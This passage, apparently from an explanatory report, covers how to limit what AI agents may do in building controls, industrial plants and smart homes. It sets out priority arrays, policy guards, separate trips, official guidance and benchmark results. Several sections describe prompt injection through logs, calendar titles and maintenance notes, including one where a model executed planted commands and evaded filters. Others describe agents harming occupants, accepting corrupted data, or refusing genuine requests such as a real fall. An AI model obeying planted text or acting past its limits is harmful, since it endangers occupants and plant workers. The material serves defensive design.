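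| Operator requests 20% | 0% | 20% | 80% | Closed |
| Smoke control releases its slot | Empty | 20% | 80% | 20% open |
| Operator releases the slot | Empty | Empty | 80% | 80% open |

The agent cannot open the damper during the fire, whatever its reasons. The controller still stores the agent's request for 80%, so the agent should check the damper's actual position and which slot is in force before reporting success.

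The old request also takes effect at the end, perhaps hours after the agent made it, when the air may no longer be stale. The program that connects the agent to the building could remedy this by clearing level 16 after, say, 15 minutes unless the agent renews the request.

Sites also use the priority levels differently. In Siemens' *Lighting Control*, a level 2 command can turn on the lights along escape routes during a fire alarm, much like the damper example. But level 8 covers both schedules and the operator's manual commands. An agent that assumed every level 8 command came from a person would sometimes be wrong.

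### Priority is not authentication

The sender of a BACnet command chooses its priority from 16 levels. *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (2026) reports that the original protocol lacks good authentication and lets any device on the network read and write values. The priority levels therefore settle conflicts between senders that use them correctly, but they do not stop an intruder or a badly configured agent from using a level meant for firefighters.

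Software can also clear a slot that someone else filled. Granderson and colleagues' software released an unnecessary override on a chilled-water valve after an operator had approved the change. That was useful, but an agent with the same access could release an override that an engineer had set to protect a repair.

Siemens' *Command Priorities and Priority Arrays* explains that users of the company's management software can command or release only the priority levels their privileges allow. This restricts an agent that has to go through the software, but not one connected directly to unprotected controllers. To keep an agent at level 16, an owner needs a program between the agent and the equipment that rejects commands at every other level.

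BACnet Secure Connect, part of the BACnet standard since 2020, encrypts messages and requires each device to have a digital certificate, according to Chipkin's *BACnet Secure Connect (BACnet SC)*. *How Digital Certificates are Used in BACnet/SC* (2026) explains that devices accept only certificates from the network's own issuer. A stranger therefore cannot join by plugging in a laptop, which removes one of the weaknesses seen in the recorded attacks on building controls.

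But the certificate originally showed only that a device belonged on the network. ASHRAE (2024), the engineering society that publishes the standard, acknowledged in an addendum that all devices on it had equal authority. A computer running an agent could have joined with a valid certificate and written to anything the operator's workstation could write to.

The addendum introduces permissions for individual devices. Each certificate can carry the device's identity number, and the receiving equipment checks whether that device may perform a protected operation, such as writing a command. The permission can be in a signed token that the sender presents or in a list stored on the receiving equipment. ASHRAE gives the example of a compromised controller for one area's airflow, which could still send false information to the main air handler but could not write to other equipment by posing as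 the workstation.

An owner could use this to let an agent's computer adjust office temperatures and nothing else. But the equipment has to support the new checks, and building controls often stay in service for many years. If a message passes through an older router that is not authorised to confirm the sender's identity, the next device removes that identity before delivering the message. A protected damper should then reject the command.

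Even when every device is up to date, each command is identified by the computer that sent it, as with Matter's access lists. An agent running on the same computer as the building's ordinary schedule would therefore have the same permissions as the schedule.

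## Official guidance and safety engineering for industrial plants

Industrial engineers have long assumed that any controller or person will sometimes give the wrong command. They therefore install separate equipment on hazardous processes that stops the process whatever the cause. Official advice on AI in plants builds on this practice and is more restrictive than the arrangements in the building trials.

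### The December 2025 guidance

CISA, the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* on 3 December 2025. The agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology.

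Their reasons are that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and that it can hallucinate, producing plausible but false information. They also point out that developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can lead to different answers. An emergency shutdown has to respond to the same reading in the same way every time.

The agencies define "safety" as physical safety but do not define a "safety decision". Deciding when to shut down a reactor is clearly one. Choosing how full to keep a tank is harder to classify, because the answer depends on whether anything else would reliably prevent an overflow.

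A model that controls no equipment can still cause an accident by giving an operator false information. The agencies list unsafe operating conditions and damaged equipment as possible results. They recommend training staff to check AI output against other evidence, such as a vibration sensor, a voltage reading or their own observations.

According to the guidance, predictive machine learning is mostly used close to the machinery, and language models are mostly used on the business networks, where they may work on data exported from the plant. This part of the guidance describes typical use and does not prohibit an owner from installing a language model in the control room.

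### Limits on what the AI can do

The agencies prefer that the plant send data out to the AI system, so that the AI never needs standing access to the plant's network. Standing access would give an attacker who took over the AI system a permanent route to the machinery. For data going to business networks, the agencies recommend one-way transfers and an audited holding area.

An agent outside such a one-way link cannot operate anything itself, so a person has to carry out its advice, as operators first did in Google's data centres. An owner who wants the agent to act has to allow some inbound connection, which is when the agencies' other measures matter most.

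The agencies advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays in the AI's response. Problems can escalate before operators notice them. If the AI only makes recommendations, staff can put these through the plant's existing process for approving changes. If it updates control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes in the plant's state to decide when to bring in a person. This is less demanding than having a person approve every command, and it may overload operators less.

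The agencies also advise owners to set safe operating limits for the equipment, mainly as a way to detect trouble. A reading outside the limits may be a sign of an attack, a changed model or drift, which is a gradual loss of accuracy as the plant stops resembling the model's training data. Detection may be enough for a room that warms slowly, but not for a process that becomes dangerous in seconds. A policy guard could use the same limits to deny commands.

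An AI agent should have its own identity in the logs, separate from those of people and ordinary machines, so that investigators and auditors can trace its decisions. A separate identity doesn't prevent the first bad command, but it lets the owner revoke the agent's access without locking out the plant's engineers.

Finally, owners should set thresholds at which the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, for example when the AI's performance falls below a required standard. The AI will fail at some point, and the process must then continue or stop safely without it. This requires a way to measure performance that does not depend on the AI, conventional controls that still work, and staff who can still use them. Owners might be tempted to save money on these. Switching the AI off on a normal working day each month would test all three.

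The agencies also tell owners to ask suppliers what AI their equipment contains and to specify when the operator can disable that AI. Some industrial devices now come with AI built in and may need an internet connection to work, so replacing a worn-out part could add an AI system and a new outside connection to a plant.

### Advice without measurements

The guidance is voluntary. In its announcement, the NSA (2025) summarised one main recommendation as integrating AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks, which leaves the owner to judge both.

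The recommendations rest on expert judgement. The agencies do not report a trial of any measure or estimate how many accidents it would prevent. Their example business case describes a fictional AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead and is meant to cut downtime by 25%. The main risk in that example is replacing parts too early, so the example offers little help to an owner who wants an agent to run a pump.

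BP, Cisco, Darktrace, Fortinet, Nozomi Networks, Palo Alto Networks and Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to the document. Most of the companies sell security products and could benefit from advice to monitor and separate networks. That interest is a reason to want measurements, but not a strong reason to doubt the advice, because its central idea, keeping protection separate from control, is decades older than language models.

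### Interlocks and safety instrumented systems

An interlock is a rule, built into wiring or software, that blocks an action unless a condition holds. For example, an interlock keeps a microwave oven from running with its door open. In a plant, an interlock might prevent a pump from starting while its inlet valve is closed. Unlike a list of permitted commands, what an interlock allows depends on the plant's state.

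Engineers often program interlocks into the same PLC that runs the process. This is cheap and prevents many accidental errors by people or agents. But a fault in the PLC, or a change to its program, may disable both the process control and the interlocks.

For the more serious hazards, engineers add a separate safety instrumented system. Each of its functions monitors for a particular danger and, on detecting it, automatically takes the process to a safe state, which is called a trip. IEC 61511, the international standard for these systems in the process industries, grades each function by how rarely it fails when needed. A function at safety integrity level 1 must fail less than once in 10 demands on average, at level 2 less than once in 100, and at level 3 less than once in 1,000.

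The standard lets engineers claim much less risk reduction from ordinary control systems. Unless they build a control system to the safety standard, they may assume that it reduces a risk by a factor of 10 at most, however good it is. They should not credit an agent that adjusts an ordinary control system with more risk reduction than the system itself.

A single fault can disable both control and protection if the two are not independent. An independent device can also fail. In December 2005 a gauge stuck on a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot in England, so the control room's display showed a steady level while the tank kept filling. A separate high-level switch should have stopped the flow, but staff had not fitted the padlock that held its test lever in the working position. The tank overflowed, the vapour exploded, and more than 40 people were injured. A network connection can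 also defeat the separation, as when the Triton attackers reached a plant's safety controllers.

Even a much better language model would be hard to qualify as a safety function through testing. Showing with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in 100 demands would take about 300 tests without a failure, and about 3,000 for once in 1,000. Running 3,000 simulated emergencies is feasible, but these figures assume that the tests are independent and resemble real emergencies, and that the model doesn't change afterwards. An attacker who plants text looks for cases that the testers missed, and a supplier's update to the model can invalidate the results. The agencies' reasons for advising against safety decisions by language models would therefore partly remain even if models hallucinated less often than those of 2025.

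### Zones and conduits

Under IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, engineers divide the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security needs. They also decide what may pass through each conduit, which is a set of communication channels between zones.

Each zone gets a target security level from 1 to 4. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental misuse, and level 4 against attackers with specialist skills and extensive resources. Safety equipment belongs in its own zone. If engineers cannot separate it from other equipment, they must treat the whole shared zone as safety-related, which usually means stricter rules for everything in it.

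The owner can fit an agent into this scheme quite easily by giving it its own zone, with one conduit that brings in sensor readings and another that carries permitted commands to the control zone. A policy guard on the second conduit checks each command. Somebody who takes over the agent can then send only the commands the guard allows, unless they also take over the guard, as attackers did with the firewalls at the Polish wind farms.

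### A tank with a separate trip

Suppose a pump fills an open tank four metres deep with a liquid that would burn anyone it splashed. The owner wants an AI agent to choose the liquid level so that the plant stores more when electricity is cheap.

The agent may request a target level between 1.5 and 2.5 metres. A policy guard outside the model denies any other value, and a PLC turns the pump on and off to hold the approved level. An alarm sounds at 3 metres. At 3.4 metres, a separate float switch trips a relay that cuts power to the pump. The agent and the PLC have no connection through which they could change the switch or the relay.

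| Event | Policy guard | PLC | Separate trip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent requests 2.2 m | Allows | Fills to 2.2 m | Does nothing | Normal operation |
| Planted text leads the agent to request 3.8 m | Denies | Keeps the old target | Does nothing | Normal operation |
| Agent requests 2.4 m, but the PLC's level sensor is stuck at 2.0 m | Allows | Keeps pumping | Stops the pump at 3.4 m | No overflow |
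| Intruder reprograms the PLC to keep pumping | Never sees the command | Keeps pumping | Stops the pump at 3.4 m | No overflow |
| Sensor sticks at 2.0 m in a plant whose trip uses the same sensor | Allows | Keeps pumping | Never acts | Overflow |

If the pump raises the level by 5 centimetres a minute, an operator who hears the alarm has 20 minutes before the tank overflows. The trip acts after eight minutes, leaving 12 for somebody to close a valve by hand if the relay sticks. A small, fast-filling tank might leave only seconds, so the owner would need a narrower band or a lower trip point.

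With this design, choosing the level is much less of a safety decision, because the agent's worst request cannot by itself cause an overflow. But frequent mistakes by the agent still make an overflow more likely. Suppose that the level gets out of control once in ten years and the trip fails once in every 100 times it is needed. The tank then overflows about once in 1,000 years. If the agent's mistakes mean that the plant needs the trip once a year, the tank overflows about once in 100 years, even though the trip is just as reliable. (Engineers use this simple multiplication only when a trip acts about once a year or less.) A sensible owner would treat every trip as an incident and withdraw the agent's permission to change the level until somebody had found the cause.

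The agent could also do harm inside the band. It might switch the target back and forth until the pump wore out, so the guard should limit how often the target can change. If the tank held water for fighting fires, 1.5 metres might be too low. If the tank supplied cooling water to a reactor, stopping the pump could be dangerous, so the engineers would need a different trip.

The agent should not be able to reset or bypass the trip. When staff bypass it for testing or repair, the agent should lose its permission to change the level until the trip is back in service.

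### Permission for a single value

CISA wrote *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) with four other US government bodies and released it in April. Under zero trust, the system checks the identity and circumstances of each user or device before granting access, even if they are already on the right network, and the plant's defenders assume that an intruder is already inside. The guide does not discuss AI, but several of its recommendations apply well to AI agents.

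Owners can set separate read and write permissions for individual data points in a PLC. In the tank example, the agent could read the level and the pump's status but write only the target. These permissions are more precise than Matter's access lists for home devices, but they do not limit the target to 2.5 metres, so the plant also needs the guard.

CISA and its co-authors also recommend granting privileged access only when somebody needs it and for a limited time. Operators already do this for suppliers who connect remotely during a maintenance window. An agent that adjusts a tank once a day could have write access for ten minutes instead of 24 hours. This would cut the time in which a thief could use that access by more than 99%, but it would not protect against a mistake made during those ten minutes.

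Older equipment often cannot enforce any of this, and owners often disable the secure versions of newer protocols to make equipment easier to connect. In these cases the guide recommends controls outside the equipment, such as a gateway or a single monitored entry point for remote users. The gateway would have to record which commands came from an agent, because the PLC could not distinguish them from other commands.

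For emergency access, the guide recommends documented procedures and possibly "break-glass" accounts, which are closely audited logins that staff use only when normal access fails. An agent should not be able to use these accounts or lock people out of them.

The guide also distinguishes everyday operation from changes to the system. Before a change, a review board examines its engineering, its effects on safety and operations, and the maintenance it will require, and staff back up the system before and after. An agent could set a new tank target within an approved band without repeating this process, because the engineers reviewed the band. If an agent wrote new PLC code, the code would need the full review, which would take up much of the time saved by having the agent write it. The guide also recommends a second proof of identity for changes to a critical system's logic. In existing plants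 that proof is often physical presence, which a language model cannot supply.

Other official advice from 2026 concerns agents in general. In May, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*, written with the NSA and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The guidance recommends starting with lower-risk tasks and building in security from the start, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC Publish Joint Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems*. In October, NIST, CISA and the NSA listed ten voluntary practices for handling incidents with rogue agents, according to Townsend's (2026) *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*.

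### European rules from December 2027

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets binding requirements for high-risk AI, which includes AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. Suppliers of these systems must manage risks, keep technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and cybersecurity. The December 2025 guidance advises against using a language model for safety decisions, but the Act allows one that meets its requirements.

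*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The National Law Review lists critical infrastructure among the affected uses.

The regulation also changed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. The regulation's introductory text explains that AI meant solely for tasks such as optimisation, automation, convenience or helping users has no safety function.

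The tank agent is meant to save money on electricity, so it has no safety function. Under the second part of the definition, it could still be a safety component if its failure endangered people. The owner can argue that it would not if there is an independent trip, but that argument is much weaker without one. This reading seems natural, but courts and regulators have not yet tested it. The supplier states the intended purpose, which gives it an incentive to call a product an optimiser.

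Systems on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the duties unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A supplier that has lawfully sold one unit of a model by then can keep selling identical units. Because plant computers last so long, some exempt systems could still be running in the 2040s. It is unclear whether replacing the language model inside an agent would count as a significant change, though doing so could alter the agent's behaviour more than most hardware changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

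The European Union moved machinery out of the AI Act's main requirements and told the European Commission to add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### How much autonomy to allow

Gamble and Gao, who described Google's cooling system, make the best-documented case for letting software act without a person approving each command. Google's operators asked for this change themselves. The system chose settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. Nobody could consider that many decisions properly, and waiting for a person each time would lose much of the benefit.

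Staff shortages strengthen this argument. If a small water utility cannot fill its night shift, the alternative to an agent may be having nobody on duty. This is a good reason to automate, but not necessarily with a language model, since ordinary controllers have run pumps overnight for decades.

Raymond Sheh and Martin Stanley of NIST expect infrastructure to rely increasingly on AI to meet demand for safety, reliability, capacity and efficiency. Their *Concept Note* (2026) proposes a guide to trustworthy AI for this purpose. Their argument supports wider use of AI, which does not necessarily mean letting it act unsupervised.

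On the other side, CISA and its partners argue that AI is unreliable, that its mistakes can escalate before anyone notices, and that staff who depend on it lose the skills to take over. David C's advice to assume that an attacker can use any of the agent's tools also supports caution. More connections also give attackers more ways in. In its alert on attackers' AI tools, CISA urged organisations to limit the equipment they expose to the internet, and an agent that relies on a model in a distant data centre needs some connection to that data centre.

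The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Google's software was not a language model, and it worked only within limits that people had set. The agencies advise limiting unsupervised control but do not rule it out. The remaining dispute is whether a person should approve each command or only the limits within which the software chooses.

For the tank, approving the limits seems enough. The level changes slowly, the guard checks every request, and the trip works even if everything else fails. Having a person approve each new target would add little, and that person might soon stop reading the requests. The case for individual approval is much stronger when the agent can change a PLC's program, when the process moves too fast for anyone to recover it, or when no independent trip exists. In the last case, installing one would probably do more good than adding an approval screen.

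An owner could reach this arrangement in stages, letting the agent first read data, then recommend targets, and finally set them within a narrow band. Records from each stage would help the owner decide whether to move to the next, especially records of how often operators rejected a recommendation and how often the guard denied a command. But CISA and its partners do not say how low the rejection rate should be, or how many months of good results an owner should see, before moving on.

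## Experiments on wrong commands and misleading sensor data

In simulated homes, language models now carry out most plain commands correctly, but they still often fail to schedule actions for later. They make these mistakes even when the data is accurate and nobody is attacking the system. False sensor readings and planted text cause further errors, and each needs a different defence.

### Mistakes with nobody attacking

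*SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in a simulated home that follows the Matter standard. The home has 17 types of device, and the simulator calculates how they change the temperature, humidity, light and air quality in each room over time. Half of the 600 test requests are impossible, for example because the room has no humidifier or the air conditioner is already at full power, and the agent has to find the obstacle and explain it. For the rest, the agent must reach the goal and usually must also look up which devices are in the room, so a lucky guess does not count.

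An early round of the test covered 11 models, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored highest, at 54% overall. The leading models carried out more than 84% of explicit commands, such as setting an air purifier to full speed, but at most 66% of indirect ones, such as "it feels too sticky". GPT-4.1 completed 50% of requests to do something at a set time and 34% of requests to coordinate two appliances. The researchers later extended the test to 18 models. GPT-5.1, which reasons at length before it answers, was much better at scheduling but took three to five times as long.

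GPT-4.1 mostly understood what people wanted. When it failed at an indirect request that was possible, 71% of the failures came from a wrong device or command and only 11% from a misread intention. In another case, a user wanted to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that did not exist, and the model operated the one in the living room. A list of permitted devices would not prevent this if it included the living room heat pump.

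More than 40% of the successful explicit commands began with an invalid tool call, which the model corrected after reading the error message. An owner who locked out an agent after one invalid command would lose many requests that would have succeeded. The agent cannot correct scheduled commands this way, because the simulator confirms that it has stored the schedule without checking whether the commands will work, and sends the agent no error if they later fail. Real platforms cannot be sure in advance that the commands will work either, because somebody may change a device's settings before the schedule runs. A hub could still check the schedule against the current state of the home when the agent creates it, and notify the user if a command later fails.

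*SMH-Bench* (2026), by researchers at the appliance maker Midea and four universities, is a larger test with newer models. Its 1,100 tasks take place in homes ranging from small flats to one with 31 rooms and 135 devices. A control task counts as a success only if all the devices outside the request stay as they were. The researchers tested 13 models in two ways. In one, the models had tools to inspect the home step by step. In the other, they received a summary of the home and had to answer immediately. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average in both.

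| Type of task | Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools | Gemini 3.1 Pro with a summary |
|---|---|---|
| One plain command | 94.0% | 95.3% |
| Several devices or conditions | 84.4% | 81.2% |
| Ambiguous request | 92.0% | 72.7% |
| Schedule or automatic rule | 64.0% | 70.7% |
| Follow-up in a conversation | 88.5% | 87.5% |
| Remembered preference | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Question about the home | 88.0% | 94.0% |
| Average | 85.2% | 83.5% |

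No model scored higher than 70.7% on schedules and automatic rules. This low score matters for permissions because a wrong rule can run every day after a single approval. Newer models are more capable and would probably score higher, but an owner still has good reason to let an agent switch on a heater when asked before letting it write a rule that switches the heater on all winter.

Tools helped most with ambiguous requests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 61% to 91% when it could look things up before deciding whether to act or ask. DeepSeek-V3.2's failures often came from acting on too little information when it had no tools, and tended to come from making too many calls when it had them.

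Large homes were harder. When given a summary, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 95% in the simplest homes and 84% in the most complex one. Exposing fewer devices to an assistant may therefore reduce its ordinary mistakes as well as limit what it can do if misled.

Models seem to be particularly weak at choosing the right device. *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* (Zhang, Lange and colleagues, 2026) splits each command into an operation, a device, a setting and a value. The four models tested, all from the Qwen family, were least accurate at choosing the device. The researchers work on Amazon's Alexa, and some of their test data came from the company's own records.

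### What 38% and 89.9% measure

Older results are much lower. HomeBench, a 2025 collection of about 175,000 test requests, includes a category of requests that mix possible and impossible instructions for several devices, and the best model originally succeeded on only 38% of these. The 89.9% already mentioned for newer models comes from a sample of 250 such requests that Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez drew.

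Models have clearly improved, but the 38% and 89.9% figures measure different things. The 38% is a success rate, which *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) defines as the share of requests for which the agent's commands and error messages exactly match the correct ones. The 89.9% is an F1 score, which gives partial credit. If a request needs ten commands and the agent sends ten, nine of them right, its F1 score is 90%, but the request counts as a failure in the success rate. The success rate is the more useful measure when a single wrong command could do harm, such as by opening the garage.

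Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez calculated F1 for each request and averaged the scores. An average of 89.9% could mean that the agent handled 89.9% of the requests perfectly and got nothing right in the others, or that it made one mistake in nearly every request. For permissions, it would be more useful to know how often the agent sent an unwanted command. Yu and colleagues report this for their home agent, counting tasks with extra commands separately from tasks with missing ones.

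### When the right command hurts somebody

In these tests a command is correct if it does what the user asked. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead tests harmless-sounding requests that are dangerous because of what is in the room. The agents control a simulated robot arm and receive camera images. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to close a microwave while a cat was in the way of the door, the model planned to avoid the cat but still hit it.

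The test has 91 hazardous scenes, in which the only safe response is to refuse, and 12 similar scenes without a hazard. The researchers tested twelve models, including the newest from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When asked only whether an instruction was risky, ten of the models correctly identified more than 87% of the hazardous instructions. When the models controlled the arm, only Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon refused in more than 70% of attempts, and they still caused harm in 26% and 24%, respectively. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 39%.

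Across all models, the average rate of harm was 50% when the danger was visible only in the image and 25% when it was also clear from the wording. In about half of the harmful attempts, the agent never mentioned the hazard or the potential victim in its notes. Because the simulator cannot simulate fire, an attempt counted as harmful if it produced a dangerous arrangement, such as a tissue box on a lit burner.

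As with a robot arm, whether a home hub can safely close a garage door or motorised shutters depends on what is in the way. The hub usually has less information than these models had, because many homes have no camera pointing at the door. A sensor that stops the door when something blocks it works even if the agent hasn't detected the obstacle.

The results give only limited support for having an agent ask a second model "is this risky?" before each action. Chang and colleagues asked the question only about hazardous scenes, so a model that called everything risky would have scored 100%. Their results don't show how many harmless requests such a check would block.

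### False readings and planted instructions

Device data can mislead an agent by being false or by containing words that the agent treats as an instruction. For example, if a thermometer reports 5°C in a warm nursery, the agent may reasonably turn up the heating. Words treated as an instruction may appear in a device's name, a log entry or a television programme. In the 2025 calendar attack on Gemini, they were in the title of a meeting.

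A useful defence against planted text is to accept only typed values. Before data reaches the model, a program checks that it has the expected form, such as a temperature between −30 and 60°C or one of the words "open" and "closed". An attacker therefore cannot use a temperature field to give the agent instructions. However, the check does not stop plausible false readings, because the program accepts a reading of 5°C whether or not it is true.

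| Defence | Against a false reading | Against planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Typed values | No help if the value is plausible | Blocks text in fields that need only a number or a fixed choice |
| Filter that looks for instructions | No help, because there is no instruction | Catches some |
| Second, independent sensor | Helps if the two do not fail together | Little help |
| Fixed limit on the command | Limits the harm | Limits the harm |

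*When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools* (2026) makes the same distinction for agents that investigate cyberattacks. If a corrupted tool returns only plausible but wrong data, defences that look for instructions do not apply.

Numerical sensor readings may be converted to text before they reach the model. *RIPA* (2026) describes a robot whose software turns 360 distance readings into a short description of the obstacles around it and puts that description in the system prompt, where developers normally write the model's instructions. Someone who falsifies the readings can therefore give the model a false description of the room without any access to the prompt, even if the software works as intended.

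Models often accept misleading data. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models with web search, a tool for running code and a second model as an assistant, and deliberately corrupted some of the results. On average, the agents adopted more than a third of the corrupted results from each tool, and 68% of those from web search. They sometimes questioned a result in their reasoning, or even worked out the right answer, but still gave the user the wrong one without a warning.

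Instructions to verify results reduced this for all three tools and barely affected accuracy when the results were correct. The percentages may not carry over to a home, because the tools tested were not home sensors such as thermometers. Verification also requires something to check the result against. An agent can search the web again, but if the only thermometer in a room is wrong, a second reading will give the same wrong number.

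### Checking one sensor against another

Suppose the nursery has three thermometers, which report 20, 21 and 5°C. A program outside the model can take the middle value, 20, and ignore the faulty reading. With only two thermometers, the program could detect a disagreement but not identify which thermometer was wrong. It might then keep the heating at a moderate setting, refuse any large change from the agent, and alert a parent.

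This works only if the sensors are independent. Three thermometers above the same radiator will all read too high, and somebody who controls the hub they report to can falsify all three readings. The Polish and American attackers described earlier could interfere with many devices from one place, so three sensors on one network may give much less protection than three on separate networks.

Different kinds of measurement can also be checked against each other. In the example of the tank that an agent fills when electricity is cheap, the pump raises the level by 5 centimetres a minute. If the pump has run for four minutes and nobody has drawn off liquid, the level should have risen by 20 centimetres. A sensor stuck at 2.0 metres would fail this check long before the level reached the emergency switch at 3.4 metres. To pass this check, an attacker would have to falsify the pump's status as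 well, or make the reported level rise at the expected speed.

Electricity networks suit this approach because the laws of physics link the voltages and power flows at different points. *GridAnchor* (2026) uses those links to check messages from specialised AI agents that help run a simulated local network. If a message conflicts with the measurements, the system queries the agent again and repairs the result. It correctly identified the agent at fault in 82.2% of the steps with an error. On the test days, it kept the voltage within limits everywhere, but the additional safety meant more curtailment, which is a reduction in what generators supply. The system curtailed 8.9% more power than an expert benchmark did.

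The system detected errors only slightly better than the best of six alternatives, scoring 0.846 against 0.837 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A method that checked whether answers were consistent, and was given the error threshold in advance, scored 0.874. Simpler detectors came close to the full system in operation when they used the same repair step, so detection was not the system's main advantage. An owner might therefore spend less on a sophisticated detector and more on deciding what happens after an alarm.

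GridAnchor checks what the agents report against measurements, so it depends on those measurements being mostly right. It can also miss an old but internally consistent message, or a wrong forecast for a single point in the network. A time stamp on each reading would help with old data. For example, a hub could reject temperature readings more than ten minutes old. This rule is easy to write and does not depend on the model.

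*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) examines false meter readings given to an agent that tracks electricity demand. A language model explains the agent's behaviour to people. Small errors in the readings are harder to catch than large ones because an error below the agent's usual forecast error looks like ordinary noise. But ordinary noise makes readings sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so comparing the meter with a second one over several days could reveal an error that is always in the same direction.

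A model might also detect on its own that a device is behaving strangely. *SmartBench* (2026) tests this with anomalies that are visible in a device's state alone and anomalies that are strange only in context. For example, an oven at 200°C is normal at dinner time but alarming when nobody is home. The researchers had GPT-5 generate some of the normal device states because real data is expensive to collect, so even a high score would leave doubts about how well a model handles real devices, such as an ageing thermostat.

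### Instructions in logs and maintenance notes

The clearest measurements of how often AI models follow instructions planted in machine data come from cloud computing. *LogJack* (2026) tested eight models that diagnosed faults from system logs containing planted instructions. Some of the agents could also run commands. Under one of three types of prompt, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B carried out the planted command word for word in 86.2% of its trials. The model dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence of how often a current model would do the same.

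The researchers also tested filters from Amazon, Google and Microsoft and an open-source classifier. The formatting of the logs defeated every detector that screened incoming text. This is a good reason not to let a filter decide whether an agent that reads logs may also operate equipment. A building's heating system produces similar logs, and an agent looking for a fault has to read them. Limiting the agent to proposing repairs reduces this risk if a person or program that has not read the log issues the command to carry them out.

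Some jobs require the agent to use free text. One task in *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) is to write work orders from sensor logs and technicians' maintenance notes. A note that a bearing "sounds rough after a restart" may be more useful than any fault code. To limit the risk, one model with no other tools could read the note and choose from a fixed list, such as "inspect", "replace" or "no action". A second program would then receive only that choice.

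Because the first model can only choose from a short list of typed values, planted text cannot create a new command, but it may still lead the model to choose "no action" for a bearing that is about to fail. The second program then receives a valid but false value, and the owner needs a vibration sensor or an inspection to detect the error.

### Television, screens and overheard speech

Assistants with cameras and microphones can also pick up words that nobody meant for them. In *PromptShield Home*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether such an assistant can distinguish a genuine request from words from a television, a conversation or a screen. They acted out and filmed scenes in a home, and at least five of them had to agree on the right response to each scene.

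The test has 17 scored video clips. In 14, the assistant should take no action. One of these shows somebody in a yoga pose that looks like a fall, and others show people talking to each other. The assistant should act in the remaining three, which show a real fall and two clearly spoken commands. Two unscored still images test only whether the assistant can tell if a room is occupied. For each clip, the assistant can act, refuse or ask the user, and asking counts as not acting.

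| System | Wrong actions (of 14) | Right actions (of 3) | Questions (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional detectors | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Vision model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision model with a scene description | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vision model with a speech transcript | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Audio-visual model | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Audio-visual model with a scene description | 1 | 0 | 14 |
| Audio-visual model with a speech transcript | 0 | 0 | 17 |
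| Majority vote of three answers | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Three specialist roles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A judge deciding between two models | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Conventional detectors look for a wake word, a body position or words on a screen. The researchers wrote down what a typical detector would do with each clip instead of running one. Every scripted scene contained something that would set a detector off, so the researchers recorded an action for every clip. Real detectors sometimes miss things, so they would probably take fewer wrong actions than this, and fewer right ones.

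The models had the opposite problem. All nine set-ups missed the real fall, and only the one with a judge completed a genuine command. Adding a speech transcript to the vision model raised its wrong actions from zero to four, which the researchers attribute to errors in the transcripts. Transcripts also leave out the tone and direction of a voice, which help people tell whether speech is coming from a television or from somebody in the room.

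The scores make some of the refusals look worse than they were. Asking "did you want the light off?" is a smaller failure than ignoring the request, and asking someone who may have fallen whether they need help is sensible if an alarm follows when they don't answer. But the audio-visual model's questions did not reflect good judgement. When the researchers ran one version of it five times with different random seeds, its decision changed between runs on 16 of the 17 clips.

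These numbers are not reliable estimates of rates in real homes. At 95% confidence, a system that made no mistakes on 14 clips could still act wrongly up to about 19% of the time, and one that completed none of three clips could still have a true success rate of up to 63%. These limits also assume that the clips are a fair sample of home life, but the researchers scripted them to be difficult. The study used open models of modest size, mainly one with 30 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. It did not test the leading commercial models, which are far more capable.

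Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that detectors and models complement each other. If a perfect judge chose between the detectors and the vision model for each clip, the combination would be right on 16 of 17 clips, or 94.1%. They call this an upper limit, since they did not build such a judge. The result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a perfect judge choosing between a program that always acts and one that always refuses would be right every time, even though neither program assesses the clip.

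For falls, they suggest letting a motion sensor or radar raise the alarm and having a model filter out false ones. This calls for caution because six of the nine set-ups would have cancelled the alarm for the one real fall. The three audio-visual set-ups asked the user instead. It would be safer to let the model delay the alarm for a few seconds while it asks the person, but not cancel it without an answer.

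### Counting wrong actions and completed requests separately

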